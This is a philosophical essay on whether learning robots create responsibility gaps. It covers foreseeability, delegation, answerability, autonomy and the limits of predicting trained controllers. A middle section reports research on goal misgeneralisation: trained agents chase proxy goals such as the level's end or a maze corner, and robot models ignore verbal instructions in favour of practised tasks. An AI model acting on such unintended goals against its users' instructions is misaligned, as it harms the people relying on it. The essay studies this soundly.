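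That is a sensible test, but its result depends mostly on foreseeability. Suppose the engineers of Matthias's robot dog had rewarded low battery use. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense for a person to deny intending the means she takes to her end. But the engineers did not choose galloping as a means, since it had never occurred to them. They are responsible for the child's injury if they could have expected a reward for saving power to produce a gait that is unsafe around children. Otherwise, it is hard to see how their innocent wish to save power would make them responsible.

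The robots in *TASC* that stood still in an empty hall illustrate the difficulty, because other policies trained with the same intentions did not have this defect. A company that sold a defective policy would be responsible because it had failed to test it, or had tested it and sold it anyway.

The result also depends on how broadly one defines the category of harm. Perhaps nobody foresaw that the dog, galloping to save power, would run into a child. Many people could have foreseen that it might hurt someone by moving too fast, and anyone can foresee that a machine might cause some harm. Hilbert asks for "the appropriate level of generality", which leaves courts with the same dispute as philosophers about how specific foresight has to be.

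Hilbert's argument works better against the claim that learning in operation frees the manufacturer from responsibility. A robot dog that changes its gait in the family's apartment still learns under the objective that the manufacturer set, so the company can't say that the new gait has nothing to do with its decisions. Hilbert thinks this connection would break only if a system could replace its objective with goals that derive from no human input, and he says no existing system can.

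### Deploying what one does not understand

A drunk driver who hits a child may have had little control over the car and may hardly have noticed the child. This does not excuse him, because he chose to drink and then to drive. Porter draws on the general principle that someone who is responsible for her own loss of control or knowledge cannot use that loss as an excuse. She can be responsible for it because she caused it or because she went ahead knowing that it would happen, and the drunk driver did both. Engineers who train a policy instead of writing rules cause a loss of control, and a hospital that deploys the robot knows that nobody can predict its every move.

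This argument uses Matthias's third premise against his conclusion. If no one can predict what a learning machine will do, its manufacturer presumably knew that when it sold the machine. The lift company that says "no one could have known what it would do" is therefore also admitting that it sold a lift it knew was unpredictable.

The comparison with drunk driving has limits. Driving drunk is wrong even if nobody gets hurt, because the risk is high and the driver seldom has a good reason to take it. Selling a hospital robot is not wrong in that way. People also reasonably use many things they do not understand. Anaesthetists use drugs whose action on the brain nobody can fully explain, but they are not reckless, because long experience has shown how often the drugs harm patients.

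People who deploy a robot are not necessarily at fault for not knowing how its policy works, but they are at fault for not knowing how often and under what conditions it hurts people, if they could reasonably have found out. A hospital that tests the corridor robot only among its own staff and then sends it onto a dementia ward is to blame for its ignorance, even if nobody had imagined the accident that follows. A company has little excuse for such ignorance if its robots' policy is frozen. If its robots keep learning, it needs a good reason for neither repeating its tests nor limiting what they can learn.

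Some harms will remain unforeseen even with all this care. Porter admits that it is unclear how much foresight one can demand, since even regulators struggle to estimate the risks of complex systems. She therefore bases her case on delegation rather than negligence. In her view, people who use an autonomous system delegate a task to it, much as a manager asks an assistant to arrange a meeting. They start the task, put the system in their own place and authorise it to act, so its results count as theirs whether or not they foresaw them. Starting something is not enough by itself, since someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. Porter traces responsibility to the developers who set the system's limits, the regulators who approve it and the user who hands the task over. All of them would have to answer for Tom's injuries, even if none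 was careless.

Porter sets a strict test for whether they are also to blame. To escape blame, they must have avoided negligence, considered moral questions such as whether the risk falls fairly on those exposed to it, and had a purpose good enough to justify the risk. The care home might pass, because it used the lifting robots to help its residents and spare its staff exhausting work. Porter also imagines a woman, Jacinta, whose self-driving car hits a child on the way to the supermarket. She was not clearly negligent, but if she used the car only for her own convenience, she is to blame under Porter's test.

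This test seems too strict. If Jacinta had driven to the supermarket herself and hit the child through no fault of her own, few people would blame her. If the self-driving car is the safer driver, she is to blame under the test for making the safer choice. Porter replies that delegation imposes a different kind of risk, because a machine causes the harm and there may be no person with enough control to prevent it. Pedestrians probably would not accept a higher chance of injury to avoid that kind of risk. But one can reject the test and still accept that people who delegate a task to a robot must answer for the result.

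### Too many people to answer

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, also thinks that people must answer for harms they did not foresee, but he does not rely on delegation. On his account, a person must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if she did nothing wrong.

His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Like every driver, he had a duty to guard against hitting people. It would be callous of him to say that the accident had nothing to do with him, and the child's parents are entitled to ask him about it. He can answer briefly, perhaps by saying that he took every care and that what happened was beyond his control.

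To explain why the driver owes even this much, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If someone fails to do what she had reason to do, that reason remains, and she now has reason to do the next best thing. A mother who could not take her children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The lorry driver took every precaution anyone could ask of him, but the precautions did not achieve their purpose. The next best thing is to face the family and answer their questions. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases but says that it is not a conclusive argument. Most answerability theorists disagree, because they hold that a person is answerable only for what reflects her judgement, and there was nothing wrong with this driver's judgement.

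Kiener argues that when an AI system causes harm, many people are in the lorry driver's position. Suppose Carol designs software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road is clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day, the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan must both answer for it, and so must any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed to it.

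Kiener holds that one person's responsibility does not shrink when more people are responsible. In Kiener's view, a person either has to answer or does not, although a larger contribution may strengthen the duty to answer. Tibebu and Shemtaga instead assume that responsibility is divided among people, since they require everyone's shares to add up to one.

Kiener concludes that AI produces too much responsibility instead of too little. A victim cannot realistically demand answers from everyone involved, and it would be arbitrary and unfair to single out a few. He suggests that someone could volunteer. If a director of the company publicly takes responsibility, the victim can direct the questions to her without treating her unfairly.

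*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, distinguishes cases where many people are responsible from a true responsibility gap. Nearly 200 people died when the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had put no lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what. But the case does not show that Carol and Dan are morally responsible for the crash, because they are supposed to be blameless and the people responsible for the ferry disaster had made mistakes.

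Kiener's conditions do not mention prediction, so they apply equally to frozen policies and to policies that keep learning in operation. They also make opacity less of an obstacle, because Carol has to explain her own conduct and not how the network works. However, Kiener simply assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI has a general duty to guard against the risks normally associated with it. If they do, it follows almost directly that many people are answerable. Someone who doubts that buying tyres gives Dan a duty concerning the software's mistakes in fog will hold fewer people answerable.

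There may still be no one to blame. Kiener replies that people can blame those whose answers reveal a fault, and he challenges his opponents to explain why anyone would need more blame than that. *Responsibility gaps and technology* attributes the disagreement to how philosophers think about responsibility rather than to advanced technology. It lists the weight given to reactive attitudes, such as resentment, among the main points still in dispute. A philosopher who thinks that being responsible means being a fitting target of resentment will not accept that a blameless Carol can close the gap by giving a good answer.

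### Whether a gap would matter

Königs allows that responsibility gaps may arise, but only where nobody was careless or malicious. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, quotes him at length but disagrees. Königs thinks the most compelling worry is that if no one is responsible for what robots do, no one is under pressure to prevent harm. He answers that an engineer who behaves negligently is still to blame, however autonomous the robot is, so the pressure to take care remains. The gap only spares people who did nothing wrong, and it is not obvious why anyone should want to blame them. In the fleet example, a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would face no blame for its 200 injuries, but it would have to keep taking those precautions to remain blameless.

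Champagne replies that an unproblematic responsibility gap is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers no one, because "gap" implies that responsibility is missing where there ought to be some. Königs had anticipated this reply, and says that if a gap is by definition a problem, then there are no gaps. Champagne would count that answer as "incremental progress", but it would not be much, because the two would still disagree about whether anything is missing after an accident for which nobody is to blame.

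Champagne also argues that Königs cannot rely on negligence, since by definition no one can foresee and limit what an autonomous agent does. He compares such an agent to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys that choose their own direction. He doubts that it would be fair to hold a police officer responsible for where such bullets went, or that police should carry such guns at all.

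This argument concerns robots that are autonomous in a strict sense close to free will, which Champagne says no one has built yet. He claims that it would not matter whether Disney or the Taliban had made such a robot, because its maker would have no causal connection to its choices. The maker of a trained robot matters a great deal. The collisions in *TASC* most plausibly resulted from the incentives the researchers had set, and other incentives could have changed how often they happened. Champagne accepts that an adaptive lift will tend to keep waiting times short, and if people can know a machine's tendencies, they can also be negligent about them.

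Königs's argument about incentives has a different weakness. Blame for negligence deters people only if others can discover the negligence. When an opaque robot hits a visitor, the visitor sees only the collision, while the company may have the logs and test records. A careless company could therefore escape blame by claiming to be unlucky. Hilbert proposes that courts presume a defect when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company can show that it took adequate care. Kiener's duty to answer could also help, because it applies before anyone knows whether the company did something wrong.

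## Whether learning makes a robot autonomous

Sparrow and Champagne worry most about machines that choose their own ends, and Matthias thinks that control passes to the machine as it learns. A learning robot changes in ways that no engineer decided. Whether this makes it autonomous depends on what "autonomous" means. It also depends on how one models the robot, because the same machine can be described as rewriting its own rules or as following a single fixed rule.

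### The parts of a learning controller

A learning controller consists of a policy, an objective and an update rule. The policy, written π_θ(a | o), gives the probability of each action *a* after an observation *o*, and θ stands for all the adjustable parameters. The objective is a reward in reinforcement learning and a set of demonstrations in imitation learning. The update rule turns the current parameters and some new experience into new parameters. In reinforcement learning it often has the form

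θ ← θ + α × (slope of the expected reward at θ),

where α is the step size. In imitation learning, the rule moves the parameters in whatever direction makes the demonstrated actions more probable.

Engineers choose the network layout, the reward, the update rule and the step size. In imitation learning, other people may supply the demonstrations. A random number generator usually sets the starting parameters. The robot's observations depend on its surroundings, real or simulated, and on its own earlier actions. No one chooses the final parameters θ, which result from all these factors.

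A toy version of the corridor robot has only one parameter, its cruising speed θ in metres per second. On a busy ward, it earns 10θ points per trip for speed and loses 5θ² points for near misses, so the slope of its reward is 10 − 10θ. With a step size of 0.05, a robot that starts at 0.2 metres per second moves to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9, and settles at 1. If the hospital transfers it to a quieter ward, where it loses only 2.5θ² points for near misses, the same rule takes it to 1.25, then about 1.44, and eventually to 2. The engineers wrote the reward and the step size, but they did not write in the final speed. Anyone who knows how crowded the ward is can calculate where this robot's speed will settle, but nobody can do the equivalent calculation on paper for a controller with millions of parameters.

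A robot with a frozen policy only has to compute actions from observations, so it does not need the reward or the update rule on board.

### Agency at a chosen level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose three criteria for being an agent:

- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
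- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which it changes state.

Even a kitchen timer is autonomous in this sense. More unusually, under this proposal something meets or fails each criterion only at a "level of abstraction". Floridi's *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test* defines such a level as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed range of values, together with a statement of what it represents. For a driver, the useful observable of a traffic light is its colour, which is red, amber or green, while for someone building the light it is a wavelength.

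A rock watched for ten seconds from ten metres away is not interactive. Over a longer period it is, because it absorbs heat by day, gives it off at night and slowly erodes. Floridi also considers a swinging pendulum. At a level that leaves out gravity and air resistance, it is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptive. It counts as adaptive if air resistance is included, and as interactive if the whistling sound it makes in the air is included. The criteria are therefore easy to meet, since a whistling pendulum meets all three at some level.

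Floridi and Sanders build a theory of morality on this basis that requires no free will, mental states or responsibility. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect a threshold set on the observables, and evil if any action violates it. This gives strange results for robots with a known failure rate. If the threshold is that a robot must injure nobody, by the end of the year about 200 of the 10,000 robots in the hospital fleet count as evil and the rest as good, although all run the same policy. A later chapter, *Levels of abstraction and morality*, criticises the theory's notions of both morality and agency.

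The criteria still help us ask what learning changes. The table applies them to four designs, assuming that each robot has an internal clock that sends it to its charger at night. The last design resembles a social robot that Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020) describe in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*. That robot keeps a profile of its owner. If the profile shows that he often forgets his door key, the robot starts playing memory games with him, although nobody gave it that aim.

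| Design | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable, if one observes only its surroundings and movements | Adaptable, if one counts the update rule as part of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Frozen policy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Policy that learns in operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| System that also revises its own goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Learning affects only a robot's adaptability, not its interactivity or what Floridi and Sanders call its autonomy. Whether the robot counts as adaptable also depends on the level of abstraction at which it is described. Floridi himself points out that learning software looks adaptive to a user who sees only how it interacts with its environment, but anyone who reads the code finds that it is "simply following rules".

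A little notation shows why. Someone who watches the robot from the corridor records its state *s*, say its position and speed, and what it observes, *o*. Its next state is *s′* = f_θ(*s*, *o*). When θ changes, the function f_θ changes with it, so the robot is adaptable. But an engineer can treat the parameters as part of the state and write

(*s′*, θ′) = F(*s*, θ, *o*),

where F moves the robot and then applies the update rule. F never changes. In the toy example, it is the same few lines of arithmetic on the busy ward and the quiet one. If the system also revises its goals, the engineer can add the goals to the state in the same way, and again a single fixed function covers everything the robot does.

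Conversely, a robot that has learned nothing can seem to have changed its rules. If its written rules halve its speed after ten at night, a visitor whose description of the robot leaves out the time of day will see the slowdown as a change in the rules.

The right description depends on what someone wants to know. A nurse who wants to know whether the robot will behave tomorrow as it did today needs the description that treats it as adaptable, while the other description is for someone asking whether a person wrote the rule by which the robot changed.

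The fact that a learning robot only follows rules does not show that it cannot be autonomous. If the human brain is a physical system, a sufficiently detailed description of a person would also contain only fixed laws and changing states. Some philosophers reply that human freedom escapes causal laws. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, instead sides with recent compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible without any such power, provided that they can reflect on reasons and act on them. On that view, following rules does not distinguish robots from people, and a robot's autonomy depends on what its rules enable it to do.

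### Designers of agents that change themselves

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) ask whether an artificial agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They use Floridi and Sanders's own method to argue against them, separating the user's level of abstraction from the designer's. They model the agent's behaviour as controlled by a table that may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable.

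An agent with an unmodifiable table may pass for a moral agent at the user's level, but at the designer's level it is plainly different from a human being. A frozen policy is this kind of table. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. They then consider an agent with a fully modifiable table and machine versions of learning and intention, which meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions. They argue that even this agent's designer keeps a strong moral responsibility.

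The toy robot makes this conclusion plausible. A visitor on the quiet ward sees a robot that has started driving at two metres per second. The designer sees an update rule with no upper limit on speed, and she could have added a line capping θ at 1. She chose to let the robot find its own speed without a limit, even though she did not choose two metres per second. The robot's changes to its own parameters do not excuse that choice, because she designed it to make them.

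Looking at the robot from the designer's level shows which decisions she made, but holding her responsible for the results also requires a moral principle, and she may not have been able to foresee those results. "Full responsibility" also seems too strong for a frozen policy, because other people make decisions about the robot too. A hospital might send a well-tested robot onto a ward it was never meant for, or a manager might ignore reports of near misses.

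### Operational and personal autonomy

Formosa (2021) points out in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* that operational autonomy, the ability to act without human input, comes in degrees. A robot that can handle ten wards alone has more of it than one that can handle only one.

Some engineers define autonomy to include learning. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä describe a common usage in which an autonomous machine perceives its environment, acts independently of an external operator and learns from experience. In this usage, a robot that learns in operation is more autonomous than one with a frozen policy, but only by definition.

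Personal autonomy is self-government, and Formosa sorts theories of it into two families. In procedural theories, a person's autonomy depends on how she came to act as she did, whatever the content of her values. Harry Frankfurt holds that she is autonomous if she acts on desires she wants to have. Gary Watson requires her to act on values she endorses on reflection, and John Christman requires her to act on values she would not revise if she learned what had influenced them.

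Critics of procedural theories give the example of a 1950s housewife who sincerely endorses her own subservience because her upbringing left her unable to see what is wrong with it. Substantive theories handle such cases by requiring an autonomous person to hold the right values, such as respect for the dignity of all rational agents, but their defenders must then say which values are right and why. Both kinds of theory usually require that a person's values are really her own, and that she has skills such as critical reflection and attitudes such as self-respect.

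The corridor robot has a good deal of operational autonomy but no personal autonomy on any of these theories. It has no desires about its desires and no view of its own worth. Letting it learn in operation would change its speed and routes but not give it either of these.

Funk and Coeckelbergh argue that people often confuse the two senses of "autonomous". In their view, calling a robot autonomous describes what a tool can do, while calling a person autonomous is partly a claim about how others ought to treat her. Using the human word for the machine brings in human values without argument. They quote a working definition from a 2016 European Union study, which says that a smart robot "acquires autonomy through sensors" or by exchanging data, a description nobody would apply to a child. The definition treats learning as optional.

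They propose a scale of six kinds of tool, from the hand axe to a fully autonomous tool, which they regard as science fiction. Existing social robots belong to the fourth or fifth kind. In the fourth, people set the aims and the machine solves some of the problems that arise in pursuing them. In the fifth, which they call "technical semi-autonomy", the machine also sets some aims, as the robot with the memory games does, but people still monitor it and step in when something goes wrong.

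Battaglia makes a similar charge. Like Matthias, she relies on Fischer and Ravizza's account of control, but she concludes from it that the autonomy that matters for responsibility belongs only to beings who can ask one another for reasons, give them and respond to blame. She argues that current AI systems process inputs and produce outputs but take no responsibility for either.

People do confuse the two senses of "autonomous". Someone may reason that the robot acted autonomously, that autonomous agents answer for what they do, and that the robot's maker therefore need not answer. This argument uses the word in one sense in the first step and in another in the second. Not everyone who calls machines autonomous makes this mistake. Floridi and Sanders define their terms and say openly that their moral agents need not be responsible for anything. The two senses are also somewhat related, since,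 as Formosa notes, both concern how many significant choices someone or something makes without handing them over to others.

Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, presents a more promising way to connect them, which he takes from the philosopher Margaret Boden. She treats autonomy as a matter of degree along three dimensions:

- how far an agent's own past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour;
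- how far those mechanisms arise from within the agent instead of from an outside design;
- how far the agent can reflect on them and change them selectively.

Learning does contribute to autonomy when it makes a robot's behaviour depend on its own history. Two robots that leave the factory identical and then learn on different wards will come to react differently to the same visitor. Boden sees a kind of individuality in this. Identical copies of a frozen policy lack it because they all share the same training experience.

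Learning contributes much less to reflection. Wheeler suggests that the best AI models of reflective change are arguably still older programs that can represent and edit their own explicit rules. If so, a trained network may score higher than a rule-based program on experience but lower on reflection. Wheeler also thinks the three dimensions are not enough for full autonomy, because a fully autonomous agent must be able to form its own life-plan and revise it in light of evidence. He does not rule out that a machine could do this. Some neuroscientists explain how people take on new values in terms of a kind of probabilistic updating that AI researchers already use.

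### What makes a goal one's own

The philosopher Willem Haselager, whom Hakli and Mäkelä cite on the difference between the two senses of autonomy, thinks that roboticists and philosophers talk past each other. He suggests that they instead discuss what makes a system's goals genuinely its own. In his view, an organism's goals are its own because they are part of its continuing effort to keep its body stable.

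The corridor robot also has a body of sorts, and it drives to the charger when its battery is low. But its engineers could reverse the sign of one term in the reward and train it to drain its battery just as efficiently. An animal that stopped maintaining itself would soon die and have no goals at all. On Haselager's view, then, whether a system has goals of its own does not depend on how much it learns. A robot that learns constantly might have none, even though a simple organism that learns very little could. One objection is that this view puts too much weight on survival, since people sometimes pursue their most deeply held goals at the cost of their lives.

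Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even robots that were conscious, had emotions and critically examined their own values might not be responsible, because of how they acquired these capacities. They grant robots all of these capacities because many arguments against robot responsibility rely on one that robots lack, such as consciousness or emotion, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next model.

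The argument relies on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and does it twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but, after years of reflection, values many other things more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth Ann's values. Afterwards the two women are alike in every relevant way, and Beth, on reflection, fully approves of her new life. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. If he is right, autonomy depends on a person's history as well as on what is in her mind now.

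Mele calls an attitude compelled, roughly, if the person cannot get rid of it and did not arrange this herself. Beth lost values she already had, but Mele thinks an attitude can be compelled without such a loss. If a devil created a person with values she could not shed, those values would be compelled too. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the same position as this person, because engineers give them their basic goals.

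They argue that learning does not make a robot autonomous. A robot may learn to behave in ways that its designers could not predict, but it needs an objective, such as a reward function, before it can learn anything. Without one, they write, "It will not do anything!" The designers programmed that objective, the robot cannot discard it, and everything the robot learns depends on it.

One objection is that genes and upbringing shape people too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters, and that engineering is closer to brainwashing than to growing up. They contrast robots with a soldier's son who adopts his father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows uncomfortable with the killing and ends up a peace activist. But they add that compulsion does not require an agent, which makes their position harder to defend. If a blind process can compel, evolution may have compelled people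 to fear pain and care about their children. The mercenary and the robot would then differ less in where their first goals came from than in what each could do about them later. A robot that could examine and abandon its goals, as Hakli and Mäkelä suppose for the sake of argument, would look a lot like the mercenary.

### Goals that no one chose

Learning does not weaken the argument from engineered origins if the robot learns only strategies and its designers choose the reward. Matthias's robot dog learned to gallop by itself, but it galloped to meet an objective that came from its makers. Beth would likewise be no more autonomous if she thought of her own ways to get more philosophy done.

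Hakli and Mäkelä's argument is weaker where it assumes that the goal guiding the finished robot is the one its designers programmed. A robot with a frozen policy doesn't use its reward function, and a robot trained by imitation never had one. Any goal such a robot can be said to have lies in its parameters, and may not be the one its designers had in mind.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a failure called goal misgeneralisation. In training, a proxy goal may call for almost the same behaviour as the intended goal. In a new environment the two goals call for different behaviour, and the policy behaves as if it were pursuing the proxy. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts the best-known cases, all from simulated environments. Agents trained to reach a coin in a video game ran past it to the end of the level when researchers put the coin somewhere else.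 Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right went to that corner even when the cheese was not there. In both cases the agents were still good at getting around, so the failure was not due to a lack of skill.

Ordinary training does little to prevent goal misgeneralisation, because it raises the average score. If the coin is away from the end of the level in only one training level out of a thousand, and each level is worth at most one point, then a policy that ignores the coin loses at most 0.001 points on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes instead to minimise the largest expected shortfall from the best achievable score, so that rare levels count. In simple grid worlds, training methods based on this idea were more robust than the standard one, though they did not always find the policy the theory recommends.

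*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, three vision-language-action models for robots that take verbal instructions. All three still performed well on a standard set of simulated tasks after researchers removed the instructions. When researchers gave them a different instruction in a familiar scene, the models tended to carry out the task they had practised there. Objects from the training tasks acted as "strong visual attractors".

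*LangForce* (2026) compared a similar model trained on images alone with one that also received instructions. Over 24 simulated tasks, the model without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and the model with them 47.8%. A good score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that a robot follows instructions.

*APT* (2026) explains why training leads to this result. Let *v* be the camera image, ℓ the instruction and *a* the action. The uncertainty about the instruction that remains once one has seen the image is the conditional entropy H(ℓ | *v*). If it is at most some small number ε, then the lowest training losses achievable with and without the instruction satisfy

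L(with instruction) ≤ L(image only) ≤ L(with instruction) + ε.

Suppose that 99% of the training scenes with a bowl and a plate come with the instruction to put the bowl on the plate, and the other 1% with one alternative instruction. Then H(ℓ | *v*), the uncertainty about the instruction given the image, is about 0.08 bits, and a policy that ignores the instruction does at most that much worse. If four instructions were equally common in the scene, H(ℓ | *v*) would be 2 bits. According to *APT*, training tends towards the policy that uses only the image because that policy is simpler. The engineers wanted a robot that follows instructions, but a policy trained on this data gains little by following them.

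Developers can try to correct the problem once they know about it. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) adds a term to the training objective that makes visual clues to the task less reliable for predicting actions, which encourages the policy to use the instruction.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what goals agents acquire when nobody specifies them. They trained 108 simulated agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a small maze. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. They then trained 96 of the agents a second time, in most cases with a different object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first.

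The agents chose between two objects fairly consistently, although nothing in their training specified how to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of the pairings. In about 90% of the remaining pairings, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first round of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second object did not have. Reversing the order of the two rounds could change the result considerably.

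These were toy agents, but if the result holds for robots, a company that buys a pretrained model and trains it further could end up with a robot that has preferences neither company wanted, left over from the first developer's training. The results also support those who hold designers responsible. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, with good accuracy even for kinds of training that the model had not covered. If engineers can do the same for robots, they will often be able to foresee unintended goals.

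People can sometimes discover what a trained controller has learned. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained an agent to cross a grid containing lava, using a readable decision tree as its policy. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve only that particular grid, and the agent got stuck when researchers moved the goal or the lava. Neural network policies failed in the same way, but nobody could have found the flaw by reading their parameters.

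Learned goals of this kind weaken Hakli and Mäkelä's claim that designers programmed the goals a robot acts on, but they do not make the robot autonomous. A robot arm that puts the bowl on the plate when someone has asked for the cup is acting on a goal that neither it nor its designers chose. The goal came from an accident in the data, and the arm cannot notice it, question it or give it up. Compulsion in Mele's sense does not need an agent behind it, so Hakli and Mäkelä's argument still holds in a modified form. The robot is not autonomous because training settled its goals and it cannot revise them for reasons, whether or not an engineer intended those goals.

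Learning in operation would not by itself give a robot personal autonomy. Its goals can drift as its parameters change, but they are no more its own than fixed goals would be. Only a machine that could assess its goals and change them for reasons would be a serious candidate for personal autonomy, however much or little it learned.

The positions so far also depend on facts about prediction, explanation and control. Matthias's argument requires that makers cannot predict a learning robot's behaviour well enough to be responsible for it, while his critics' replies require that injury rates stay reliable when robots enter new places or keep learning. Porter and Kiener want people to answer for what robots do, so their views depend on how much an engineer can find out about why an opaque policy acted as it did, and whether she needs to know this to answer for it. Those who hold designers responsible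 for machines that change themselves assume that designers can set limits on them, but it is not yet clear how well anyone can limit or stop a robot whose next action they cannot predict.

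## How far the behaviour of a trained controller can be predicted

An engineer trying to predict what a trained robot will do faces three separate problems. She has seen only a sample of the situations it will meet, small differences between two runs can grow as the robot acts, and the building where it works may differ from the places where she trained and tested it. Matthias treats these problems as a single inability to predict, but an engineer who can't say what the robot will do at a particular moment may still be able to estimate its accident rate.

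### Learning from a sample

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory describes what a training program can guarantee when it is trained on only some of the possible cases. Suppose that situations arrive at random from a fixed source and that each has one correct response. The program produces a rule from a sample of these situations and their correct responses. The rule's error is the probability that it gives the wrong response to the next situation from the same source. A type of problem is PAC-learnable if, for any small numbers ε and δ, some program can find a rule with an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, using a reasonable amount of data and computing. "Approximately" refers to ε, and "probably" refers to δ, the chance that the sample was misleading.

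The mathematics is short if the program chooses from a finite number N of candidate rules and one of them is correct. A rule with an error above ε gets *m* random examples right with a probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most e^(−ε*m*). The chance that any such bad rule fits the whole sample is therefore below N × e^(−ε*m*). Setting this equal to δ gives the number of examples that is enough:

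*m* = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε.

Suppose the corridor robot decides whether to stop from 20 yes-or-no readings, such as whether a door is open. A candidate rule can require a yes, require a no or ignore each reading, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, candidates. The program needs only about 2,500 examples to get an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. But the same formula gives about 1.1 billion examples if the candidates are all the settings of a network with a million 16-bit parameters. Other formulas give lower figures, but engineers mostly judge trained controllers by testing them.

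Marino and Tamburrini doubt that a robot's maker could use PAC learning to certify its product. Some problems are provably not PAC-learnable, and others do not fit the theory's assumptions. The theory assumes that the candidate rules include one close to the correct rule, and that the examples contain no mistakes. Nobody can write down the correct rule for recognising tigers in photographs, for example, so nobody can check that any candidate comes close to it. Other versions of the theory relax both assumptions, but they guarantee only a rule nearly as good as the best candidate.

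Their other objection is that, even where the theory fits perfectly, it limits only how often a rule goes wrong, not how badly. If the corridor robot's stop rule is wrong in 1% of situations, the guarantee is the same whether the robot is stopping for shadows or failing to stop for small children.

An engineer can partly get around this by counting injuries instead of wrong responses. But then the error ε must be far smaller, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. For an error of one in 100,000, the rule with 20 readings needs about 2.5 million examples instead of 2,500. Rare harms, which include most of the harms that matter, are therefore the hardest to quantify.

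Engineers test a trained program on examples they held back from training. Marino and Tamburrini point out that a good score does not rule out overfitting, in which a program picks up patterns in its data that do not hold in general. They cite a textbook by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, which describes an experiment where overfitting lowered the accuracy of decision trees by 10 to 25% on most of the five tasks. The program can overfit the test examples too, for instance if a team tries many versions and keeps the one with the best test score.

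PAC theory assumes that all the examples are drawn at random from the same source as the later cases. Engineers who collect their own data have to assume that it is representative. Marino and Tamburrini argue that this assumption is as hard to justify as any inference from past cases to future ones, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of induction.

That comparison makes the problem less specific to robots than Matthias needs it to be. A bridge engineer also assumes that next year's lorries will resemble last year's, and nobody concludes that she lacks control over whether the bridge is safe. If the problem of induction excused the makers of learning robots from responsibility, it would also excuse the makers of almost everything else.

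### Small differences in a closed loop

The theory is harder to apply to a robot in a closed loop because the robot's actions partly determine which situations it meets, and a small difference between two runs may shrink or grow.

Take two copies of a robot with the same frozen policy and start them in almost the same state, a tiny distance *d*₀ apart. Let *d*ₜ be the distance between their states after *t* steps. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which this distance grows:

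λ = lim(*t* → ∞) lim(*d*₀ → 0) (1/*t*) × ln(*d*ₜ ÷ *d*₀).

As long as the distance is small, it is roughly *d*₀ × e^(λ*t*). The two robots end up doing the same thing if λ is negative and drift apart exponentially if it is positive. Motion that diverges exponentially while staying within a limited range is chaotic. For the formula 4x(1 − x), the gap between two runs doubles at each step on average, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69.

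Suppose an engineer knows the robot's starting state to within 0.0001 and wants to predict its later states to within 0.1. If the exponent is 0.05 per step, her prediction is good for

ln(0.1 ÷ 0.0001) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 138 steps.

A sensor ten times more accurate lets her predict only ln(10) ÷ 0.05, or about 46, more steps. If the robot issues 20 commands a second, she can predict nine seconds ahead instead of seven. To double the original 138 steps, she would need a sensor a thousand times more accurate and an equally good model of the robot's surroundings, including the people in them.

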